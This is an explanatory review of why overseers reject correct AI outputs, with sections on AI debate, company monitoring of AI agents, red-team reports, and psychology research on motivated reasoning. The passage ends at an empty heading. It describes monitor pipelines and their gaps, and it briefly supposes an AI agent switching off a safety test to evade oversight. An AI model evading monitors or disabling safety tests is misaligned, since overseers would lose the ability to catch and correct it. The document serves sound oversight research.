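# When overseers reject correct AI outputs because the conclusion is unwelcome

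## What counts as wrongly rejecting a correct AI output?

An overseer is a person or group whose verdict decides whether an AI system's output is accepted, acted on or rewarded in training. An overseer makes a false rejection by refusing to accept or act on a correct output, and a false acceptance by accepting a wrong one. Researchers have measured false acceptance more often. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and found that 13 measured over-reliance (following wrong advice) and 8 measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

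An overseer may reject a true finding because it is unwelcome, meaning that it contradicts the overseer's beliefs or threatens their employer. Many false rejections have more ordinary causes, such as tiredness, and the recorded verdict is the same in both cases.

### Three settings

In a debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Training rewards the winner, so the judge's verdicts shape what the systems learn to argue. When exactly one of the two answers is right, a judge who picks the wrong side makes both a false rejection and a false acceptance. Consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, separates the two errors. One AI system argues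 for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which introduced the comparison, therefore reports judges' accuracy separately for consultants arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one.

A monitor is an AI system that reads records of what other AI systems have done and flags suspicious activity. AI companies use monitors to watch the agents that write their code and run their experiments. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which human reviewers examine flagged activity after the fact, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read only about 50, after AI systems have filtered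 and summarised the rest. A reviewer who judges correctly flagged activity to be harmless makes a false rejection. If an automatic filter discards a correct flag before anyone sees it, the company also misses a real problem, but no overseer has rejected the flag.

A red team consists of people or systems assigned to find and report faults in a product or plan. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has red-teamed automatic reviewers of agent actions at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures of varying severity in real agent records and measuring what the reviewers missed. The overseer of a red-team report is usually a whole organisation, so it can be hard to tell what its verdict is. A safety team may agree with a finding while the managers who control the release date do nothing about it. Since refusal to act counts as rejection, failing to act on a correct report is a false rejection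 even if everyone acknowledges the report.

### The false-rejection rate and the override rate

Every verdict on an output that is clearly right or wrong falls into one of four cells.

| | Overseer accepts or acts on it | Overseer rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that overseers reject, which is the number of false rejections divided by the total of the top row. Hospitals and software companies more often publish an override rate, the share of all alerts or recommendations, right or wrong, that people do not follow. This is the total of the right-hand column divided by the total of the whole table. If *p* is the share of outputs that are correct, *f* the false-rejection rate and *a* the share of wrong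 outputs that overseers accept, then the override rate equals *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). When few outputs are correct, *f* hardly affects the override rate.

The gap can be large, as it was in one emergency department in Seoul. Its prescribing software checked each order against a database of rules and warned physicians when, for example, a dose looked wrong for the patient's age or kidney function. Physicians could continue without responding. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records behind 382 of these alerts and judged both the alert and the physician's response. Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the panel judged 92.4% of their responses appropriate. Only 28 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. Physicians followed 13 of those and wrongly ignored 15, a false-rejection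 rate of 54%. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, they rightly overrode 340 and wrongly acted on 8, and the panel could not classify the response to the other 6.

The physicians handled the irrelevant alerts well, but a manager who saw only the two percentages above 90 would conclude that they had handled all the alerts well. With everything else unchanged, the override rate would have been 89.0% if they had followed all 28 relevant alerts and 96.3% if they had ignored all 28, a difference of only about seven points. Other hospitals' figures are also hard to interpret. Across 23 studies, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 46% and 96%, with 29% to 100% of the overrides judged appropriate.

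The 54% is a rough number. Although 728 medications had triggered alerts, Park and colleagues sampled only 20 frequently overridden alerts, which they expected to be less relevant. They excluded warnings about drug interactions. Agreement within the panel was moderate on whether an alert was relevant (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) and only fair on whether the physician's response was appropriate (0.28). With only 28 alerts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 70% even if they were a simple random sample.

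The study also showed that overrides are hard to count. Physicians often deleted an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The software logged these alerts as followed, but the panel counted them as overridden. The panel's totals imply that physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 sampled alerts that the log listed as followed.

The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and it did not prompt physicians to give their reasons. The Seoul figures therefore concern correct outputs that people missed for unknown reasons, and are not evidence that anyone found the alerts unwelcome.

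### Four causes of a false rejection

An overseer can reject a true claim and still have reasoned well. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true (their prior), then sees an argument that is ten times likelier to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. They should raise their estimate to about 9%, and so should still think the claim is probably false. Similarly, a Seoul physician who had learned that roughly one alert in fourteen was relevant had grounds to doubt the next one.

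Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. An overseer with this bias misuses the prior by counting it twice, once as a starting point and again when grading the evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that people who evaluate AI systems are seldom neutral at the start, and may assume that a system they are paid to evaluate must be very capable. The related automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, mostly produces false acceptances. But the same trust could lead an overseer to dismiss a true report that the trusted system had misbehaved.

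Dislike of the conclusion works through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence differently because of what they want to be true. The literature tends to conflate this with the influence of prior belief. Irving and colleagues ask whether humans "believe whatever they want to hear", but the mechanism they then describe is belief bias, in which people judge an argument by their prior beliefs instead of its logic. What people want can differ from what they believe. For example, an engineer may fully expect a model to fail a safety test but badly want it to pass.

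Overseers can reject an output out of fatigue without having any view of its claim. In alarm fatigue, people respond less to alerts after receiving many false or irrelevant ones. Park and colleagues suggest that physicians may have ignored relevant warnings because they were in the habit of overriding alerts.

Some overseers cannot follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One system says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge does not know what most of the words mean. Unless the debaters can reduce their dispute to a step simple enough for the judge to check, the correct side may lose even if the judge has no prejudice against it.

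Researchers can't separate these causes using only a record of which outputs overseers accepted or rejected. To account for prior belief, they also need the overseer's opinion from before the AI's output appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) includes this initial opinion in its definitions, with a separate category for people who start with a wrong answer, receive correct advice and keep their answer. Keeping it may be partly reasonable. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with help from two AI systems, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time when one of the systems had endorsed their own wrong answer. This is evidence about disagreement rather than unwelcome conclusions, since the teams had no stake in which answer was true beyond wanting to be right.

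To detect dislike, an experimenter would hold the evidence fixed and vary who loses if the finding is true, for example by giving the same red-team report to staff whose product it concerns and to equally qualified outsiders. If the insiders reject it more often after the experimenter has allowed for differences in their priors, motivated reasoning is the likely explanation. Fatigued reviewers should reject a larger share of findings, welcome or not, as they handle more false alarms. An experimenter would detect this by scattering known true alerts at random through a shift. An overseer who cannot follow the argument will fail when asked to restate it or carry out one of its steps, and should do better with more time or smaller steps. These causes will often combine, as when a tired reviewer stops reading and relies on a prior.

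### Who decides what was correct?

All these comparisons require someone other than the overseer to determine which outputs were correct. If the overseer's own verdict defines correctness, the false-rejection rate is zero by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a person questioning a language model about a claim. Whether each claim is true is fixed in advance, and neither the person nor the language model can look up the answer during the review. Companies face a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI observes that this reveals little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

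Debate researchers use questions with known answers, but even those answers need checking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had debaters rate how correct the official answer was after each round. The Seoul team used an expert panel. For monitors, the practical method is to plant known cases. GovAI wants companies to report how many of the synthetic attack transcripts that reach human reviewers are escalated, as a fraction. One minus that fraction is a false-rejection rate. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration has long tested airport screeners this way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images.

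Planted cases have weaknesses. Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and synthetic attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones. Planted cases are also probably better at revealing rejections caused by fatigue or misunderstanding than those caused by dislike of the conclusion, because a planted flaw doesn't delay a product launch, so reviewers have little reason to hope it isn't real. For red-team reports, an outside team can provide the independent check by trying to reproduce the fault.

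### Why both errors need reporting

Overseers could bring their false-rejection rate to zero by accepting everything, but they would then accept every false claim too. Zhang and colleagues formalize this trade-off in a model where a person accepts a claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it at the first failure or when the allotted rounds run out. Each added check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

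In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an organiser tests a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten requirements and a faulty schedule breaks one of them. The organiser picks one at random each time and never misses a breach, but in one check out of twenty sees a breach where there is none. If a schedule must pass five checks to be accepted, the organiser rejects 23% of sound schedules and accepts 46% of faulty ones. If it must pass ten, the organiser rejects 40% of sound schedules and accepts 21% of faulty ones. Which rule is better depends on how bad each error is. Zhang and colleagues therefore set two targets, a maximum probability of accepting a false claim and a minimum probability of accepting a true one. Easier checks, which people carry out more reliably, can help meet both targets.

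Past research has often examined the two errors separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *AI, Take the Wheel* reports both. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped by the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. Both errors also matter when evaluating monitors. A company that published only the share of planted attacks its reviewers escalate could get a perfect score by telling them to escalate every transcript, so it would also have to publish how many harmless transcripts they escalate.

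## Do people reject evidence because they dislike its conclusion?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts their views. They still disagree about how much of this comes from motivated reasoning and how much from prior belief. Most experiments concern politics, health or scientific research, so they apply to overseers of AI systems only by analogy.

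### Harsher marks for disagreeable evidence

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so each method supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others. Students first saw a card with a study's result, then a fuller account with criticisms and rebuttals. They rated both studies on scales from −8 to 8.

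Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect as better conducted and more convincing than the other study, and opponents did the reverse. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found the same pattern. The table gives each group's average rating of the pro-deterrence study minus its average rating of the other study.

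| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted, 1979 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| How well conducted, 2014 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| How convincing, 1979 | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| How convincing, 2014 | +4.1 | −2.2 |

People reject unwelcome evidence partly because they scrutinize arguments more closely when they disagree with them. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

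Deans-Browne and Singmann recently ran three experiments on how much people's ratings of an argument depend on its quality and on their own beliefs (described in Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). Participants rated short arguments for political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants could tell the two apart, but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. Stating their beliefs before rather than after rating the arguments made no difference.

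The three-to-one ratio depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, so it isn't a general measure of human bias. The third experiment included a more informative check. The researchers wrote arguments containing evidence for both sides, then reordered nearly the same sentences and attached the opposite conclusion. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists one successful replication in its entry *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*. The replication comes from the same group and makes the same comparison as the third experiment, so it adds little independent support.

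All these experiments measured disagreement, not dislike.

### Unwelcome medical news

Health research comes closer to measuring dislike, since nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Ditto and Lopez (1992) told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency (described in Decision Science News, *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*). Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. The researchers told some people that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People who took the unchanged strip as bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

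The researchers decided what the colour meant for each person, so the two groups should have had the same opinion of their health beforehand. But this doesn't completely separate dislike from prior belief. Most students expect to be healthy, so a result that indicates illness is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check a surprising result.

In a 1987 study of caffeine, Kunda tried to separate the effect of disliking a conclusion from the effect of prior beliefs. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Among men, caffeine consumption made no difference. If heavy caffeine drinkers doubted the article only because of what they already believed about caffeine, the men among them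 should have doubted it too. The result is good evidence for motivated reasoning if the men and women started with similar beliefs.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) later set out a general theory in which people reason with two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion and search memory for facts and rules that support it. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

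Another caffeine experiment, by Sherman and Kunda, also found this limit on motivated reasoning. Readers who had reason to dislike a study's conclusion rated its methods lower and listed fewer strengths than other readers, but they still recognised which parts of the method were stronger and weaker. If overseers of AI systems behave similarly, they will rarely deny a well-documented failure outright. They are more likely to say that the test was unrealistic or the sample too small, and these criticisms are sometimes correct.

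Kunda also reviewed experiments in which researchers encouraged accuracy by telling people they would have to justify their judgments. This reduced several common errors, but only if people were told before they saw the evidence. Sometimes it made judgments worse, because people who thought harder also gave weight to irrelevant details. Simply urging people to be accurate often failed, although instructing them to consider the opposite conclusion has worked better.

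### Do expertise and skill help?

Peer reviewers resemble overseers more closely than students do, because they are experts whose verdicts determine what happens to a piece of work. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a fictitious manuscript to 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, an effect that behaviourists strongly denied.

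Every referee read the same introduction and methods. For one group, the data showed that rewarded children stayed interested. Another group got the same graph with two labels switched, so the rewards appeared to do harm. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results agreed with behaviourism and 2.4 when they didn't. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 in the first case, roughly acceptance with moderate revisions, and 1.8 in the second, between major revisions and rejection.

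Mahoney's manuscript also said, by mistake, that the researchers had divided eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible. Three of the 12 referees who received results they agreed with noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who received results they disagreed with. Biased criticism can therefore be correct, so someone who reviews an overseer's criticisms of an unwelcome AI report may find every one justified and still miss the bias. Detecting it requires asking whether the overseer would have found the same faults in a welcome report.

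Mahoney's groups were small, and he inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for. Agreement with behaviourism also cannot explain all the results, because referees gave their lowest recommendations to manuscripts with ambiguous data, even when the discussion section interpreted the data in behaviourism's favour. Referees also overestimated how objective their judgments were. They predicted that their ratings of the methods would correlate at 0.69 with those of other referees, but the actual correlation was 0.03.

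A larger experiment, described by the science editors' association EASE in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), found a similar difference where no theory was at stake. Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of the same clinical trial. One version reported a positive finding and the other no difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. They may have had no preference about the treatment, and may simply have thought that journals prefer positive findings.

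A well-known experiment suggested that skill with numbers can make people's reading of evidence more politically biased. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked people to interpret a set of figures. When the figures were about a skin cream, numerate people of all political views did well. When the same figures were about a ban on guns, people's answers became less accurate and split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to reach the result that suits their politics.

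That conclusion has not held up well. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, a replication attempt, again found motivated reasoning overall, but didn't find more of it among more numerate people. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that this wasn't a true replication, because the new sample differed in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology. Later, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. There is no good reason to expect technically skilled overseers to be more prone to motivated reasoning than others, or to assume that their skill makes them immune to it.

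Koehler (1993) asked parapsychologists and sceptical scientists to judge reports of research on extrasensory perception, and each side gave higher marks to reports that agreed with its own position. Like Mahoney's referees, these scientists let a study's result affect their opinion of its methods. But Koehler argued that this may be defensible, because if someone has good grounds for thinking that extrasensory perception doesn't exist, an experiment that appears to find it probably does contain a mistake.

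### What would someone with no wishes believe?

Koehler's point leads to the main objection to research on motivated reasoning. A person who uses Bayes' rule to combine prior beliefs with new evidence will doubt surprising evidence even if they don't care which answer is true.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system has a serious flaw. The company's red team reports a flaw in 80% of flawed systems and in 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 such systems, 50 would be flawed, and the red team would report 40 of them. The other 950 would be sound, and the red team would wrongly report 95 of them. So 40 of the 135 reports, or about 30%, would be true.

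After reading a report, the overseer should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 30%. They can reasonably still think the system is probably sound, but staying at 5% would be unreasonable because it treats the report as worthless. A 30% chance of a serious flaw may also be a good reason to delay a release and investigate, even if the overseer is right to doubt the report.

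The same calculation is easier to extend with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying them gives odds of 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

Suppose the overseer reasons that because flaws are rare, a report of one must be poor work, and so cuts the likelihood ratio from 8 to 2. The odds become 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. This is the double counting typical of confirmation bias, since the odds of 1 to 19 already included the rarity of flaws. Judges with strong priors in AI debates can make the same mistake. The mistake becomes more serious as evidence accumulates. The next table shows what each overseer would believe after several reports, assuming the reports come from separate teams whose errors are unrelated.

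| Reports of a flaw | Prior counted once | Prior counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 10% |
| Two | 77% | 17% |
| Three | 96% | 30% |

After three reports, the overseer who counts the prior twice is only as confident as the first report justified, while the other overseer is almost certain.

But it can be reasonable to trust a report less because of what it concludes. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modelled news readers who follow Bayes' rule but can't tell directly how good a news outlet is. These readers rate an outlet more highly when its reports fit what they already believe. Hahn and Harris (2014) argued that many psychology studies that supposedly demonstrate bias fail to rule out this kind of rational inference.

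The red-team example can include such uncertainty. Suppose the figures of 80% and 10% apply only if the team is competent, and the overseer thinks there is an even chance it is careless. A careless team reports a flaw in half of flawed systems and half of sound ones. The overseer should then expect reports on 65% of flawed systems and 30% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.2, so a report should raise the overseer's belief in a flaw from 5% to about 10%.

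The report should also lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that the team is competent, from 50% to 21%. If the team had found no flaw, the estimate would have risen to 63%. An overseer with no stake in the result would therefore think better of the team when it delivered the expected answer. It would be a mistake to use the lower estimate to discount the same report again, because the ratio of 2.2 already includes the possibility that the team is careless.

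Both overseers end up at about 10%, one by counting the prior twice and the other by reasoning correctly about an unreliable source. A researcher can't tell which is which from the final belief alone, and would have to ask each overseer, before the report appears, how reliable the team is. If an overseer called the team excellent beforehand and careless afterward, the change would be suspicious.

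In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticize two common kinds of experiment. In outcome-switching experiments, researchers describe a study with the same methods to everyone but vary its conclusion. In party-cue experiments, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an opposing political party. Both designs are meant to change only what people want to believe. But changing the conclusion may also change how plausible it seems, and changing the party may change how trustworthy the source seems. So when people's judgments change, researchers can't tell whether motivation was responsible.

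Mahoney's experiment used outcome switching, and Lord, Ross and Lepper's has the same weakness, so neither can show that people rejected evidence because they disliked its conclusion. Benoît and Dubra (2016) go further in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, arguing that two groups may move further apart after reading the same evidence even if both evaluate it without bias. This doesn't prove that wishes are unimportant. Kunda had already considered the objection in 1990, and replied that the few experiments that tried to control for prior belief had produced similar results to those that didn't.

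### Separating wishes from beliefs

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Participants answered factual questions with numerical answers. For one question, they were told that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and were asked for the rate in 2016. Each participant gave a median guess, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

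Participants then received a message saying that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants weren't told which source they had and were asked to estimate the chance that it was True News. They could earn more by answering honestly.

Someone who guesses 50 thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is greater than 50 and a 50% chance that it is less. True News would send the message "greater than 50" in the first case, and Fake News would send it in the second. Both sources are therefore equally likely to send that message, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A person who started out thinking that True News and Fake News were equally likely should still think so, whichever message arrives.

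Thaler represents motivated reasoning by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log odds after the message = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

The odds here are the odds that the source is True News. Given the message, *m*₁ is how attractive it would be for the source to be True News, and *m*₂ is how attractive it would be for it to be Fake News. The number φ measures how far the person's wishes affect their reasoning, and is zero for a Bayesian. The likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the middle term disappears. Any difference between the ratings of welcome and unwelcome messages must then come from the last term. The design also rules out some ordinary errors as explanations, because people who overweight their prior, or underweight evidence in general, would still rate both messages the same.

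Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 and analysed 987 people who had passed attention and comprehension checks. *The Fake News Effect* reports that they thought messages favouring their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference was larger among strong partisans. Messages on neutral subjects fell in between, which suggests that people trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and a second experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

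Participants also gave more credit to messages saying they had outperformed others in the experiment. This is closer to the position of a developer reading a report about their own model. In related work, however, Thaler found that only men were biased about their own performance, and women were on average close to Bayesian.

Some participants may have misunderstood the task, for example by giving an average instead of a median. But Thaler found that the effect persisted among people whose stated range of answers was symmetrical, for whom the average and the median would be about the same. Others may have wanted to make a political statement rather than give their real opinion. But the half of participants who gave a second guess after the message were more likely to revise their guess in their party's direction. People who had already made their political statement in the first guess would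 have had no reason to do that.

This is some of the best evidence that people reject information because they dislike it, but the effect is modest. The average rating was 57%, so a gap of nine points means that participants put the odds of a message being true about 1.45 times as high when it was welcome. If dislike weakened a red-team report by the same factor, the overseer in the earlier example would reach about 22% instead of 30%, while the overseer who counted the prior twice reached only 10%. People at an AI company with billions of dollars at stake might have much stronger wishes than survey participants offered a $10 bonus, but Thaler's experiment can't show how much stronger.

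Other researchers have used money to make participants want a particular conclusion, which has the advantage that participants have no previous opinion to defend. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) had a computer choose one of two urns and draw a coloured ball from it. Participants saw the colour and estimated the chance that the ball came from Urn X. In some rounds, they would earn more if it did. The urns' contents also had two possible versions, and the same colour could be evidence for Urn X under one version and against it under the other.

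Wanting the ball to come from Urn X raised participants' estimates by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and most of this came from a minority. Qiao classified more than 60% of participants as Bayesians, who took both versions into account, and the money moved their estimates by 0.5 points. About 17% picked whichever version best fitted the ball they had seen and ignored the other, and the money moved their estimates by 8.4 points. Qiao's explanation is that a slight preference can make such a person switch versions, which changes their conclusion a great deal.

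Overseers often have to choose between explanations in this way. If a record shows that an AI agent switched off a safety test, the agent may have been evading oversight or the test software may have been faulty. On Qiao's account, an overseer who settles on one explanation would be more easily swayed by their wishes than one who keeps both in mind. This extrapolates from a task with coloured balls, and no one appears to have tested it on overseers.

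Earlier experiments with money or flattering feedback gave mixed results. According to Qiao's review, some researchers found that people respond more to good news than to bad, while others found no difference or the reverse. The effect of ambiguity is also uncertain. One team found that wishful thinking grew stronger as the evidence became more ambiguous, but another found that people stopped favouring good news when they didn't know how accurate the feedback was. The first result fits Kunda's theory, since ambiguous evidence makes it easier for people to justify the conclusion they want.

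What people are doing when they read the evidence may matter more than which side they are on. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. In their first experiment, participants read reasons for or against a proposed law and learned, either before or after the reasons, which party's politicians supported it. If people read the reasons in a biased way to suit their party, the politicians' support should have had more influence when it came first, but it did not.

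In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against the law. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued for the law were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side had affected how they took in the information, even though they had no prior attachment to that side. Little and Nunnari found only weak signs that people remembered information better when it helped their side, and suggest that people paid more attention to such information as they read.

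This suggests that an AI company employee who has to defend the product against a report may read the report less fairly than one who only has to assess it, even without strong feelings about the product. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since its participants spent a few minutes arguing about ballot measures.

### People usually move towards the evidence

If people rejected whatever they disliked, evidence would never change their minds and might even strengthen their original opinions. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought they had found this strengthening, which researchers call attitude polarization or backfire. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it by an average of 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favourable by 1.7.

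This finding is much weaker than the one about harsh marks. Guess and Coppock point out that every student in the original experiment read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group that had read something else. The students also estimated how much their own opinions had changed. Other researchers repeated the experiment but measured opinions before and after, and none found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate opinions more extreme, but not often.

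Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for and against the death penalty. Supporters and opponents both tended to move in the direction of the evidence. The same happened when the researchers showed people videos about the US minimum wage, which was then $7.25 an hour. Videos in favour of an increase raised the minimum wage people wanted by about $1.50 among Democrats and 80 cents among Republicans. Videos against an increase lowered it by about $1.40 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Coppock calls this parallel updating, because people with opposing views move in the same direction and so stay about as far apart as before.

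In five experiments with more than 10,000 people, Wood and Porter corrected false political claims on 52 issues and found no case of backfire, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly. They chose divisive issues, including whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, on which an earlier study had reported backfire.

These results are compatible with people's harsh ratings of unwelcome evidence, because a reader can rate a study as poor and still be slightly persuaded by it. In the original death-penalty experiment, students on both sides moved towards a study's conclusion when they had seen only its result. After reading criticisms of the pro-deterrence study's methods, opponents of the death penalty turned against it. Kunda took this as a sign that people accept unwelcome evidence until they have a way to refute it. In the 2014 replication, though, opponents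 hardly moved towards that study's conclusion even after seeing only its result.

Parallel updating also doesn't show that people change their minds enough. An overseer who goes from 5% to 10% has moved in the right direction, even if the evidence justified 30%. Guess and Coppock can rule out backfire without knowing how far a Bayesian would have moved, but they would need to know this to rule out a smaller bias. The setting may also matter. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* bases the conclusion in its title on two experiments about Barack Obama's health-care law, with 6,020 participants in total.

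People sometimes accept unwelcome arguments from an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and asked them to explain the theory and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering those reasons. The others talked to the model about something unrelated. After three exchanges, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average among those who discussed it, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues (2025) also found a reduction, including when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

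Most participants still believed their theory to some degree afterwards, but their belief had weakened a lot for such a short conversation. This is probably partly because the model answered each person's own objections, which a written report to a whole company can't do. The experiments show that people with strong contrary beliefs will often listen to a correct argument from an AI system. They provide less evidence about dislike, because the researchers didn't vary how much participants wanted the theory to be true. The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas an overseer who accepts a damaging report may have to cancel a product.

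## How often do judges of AI debates reject the side that is right?

Debate can expose a dishonest AI system only if the true side usually wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped it would, because they thought it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also saw that belief bias could cancel this advantage, because an honest debater might answer every point and still lose if the conclusion conflicted with the judge's prior beliefs. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that the danger depends on how people reason, and called for experiments with human judges.

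Researchers have since run several debate experiments. Most report the judges' accuracy instead of a false-rejection rate, but when exactly one of two answers is right, an accuracy of 84% means the judges rejected the right answer 16% of the time.

### Judges with no opinion to defend

The early experiments avoided the problem of prior beliefs. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about a short story that they could read and quote from but the judges could not see. Judges chose the right answer after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates without making a mistake, and one of them later wrote that more careful judging would have prevented many of the other judges' errors.

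In a similar 2024 experiment, the debaters were AI models, and the researchers selected their arguments for persuasiveness. With the most persuasive debaters, non-expert judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They therefore rejected the correct side 12% of the time.

These low rates may depend on the debaters having text that the judge can't see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that, in earlier work, debate helped less when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, in that situation, AI judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than those who answered the question without one.

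The judges in these experiments had no opinion about stories they hadn't read. The rates of 12% and 16% therefore show how often people miss a correct answer for reasons other than disliking it, such as carelessness or a confusing argument.

### Judges who start out wrong

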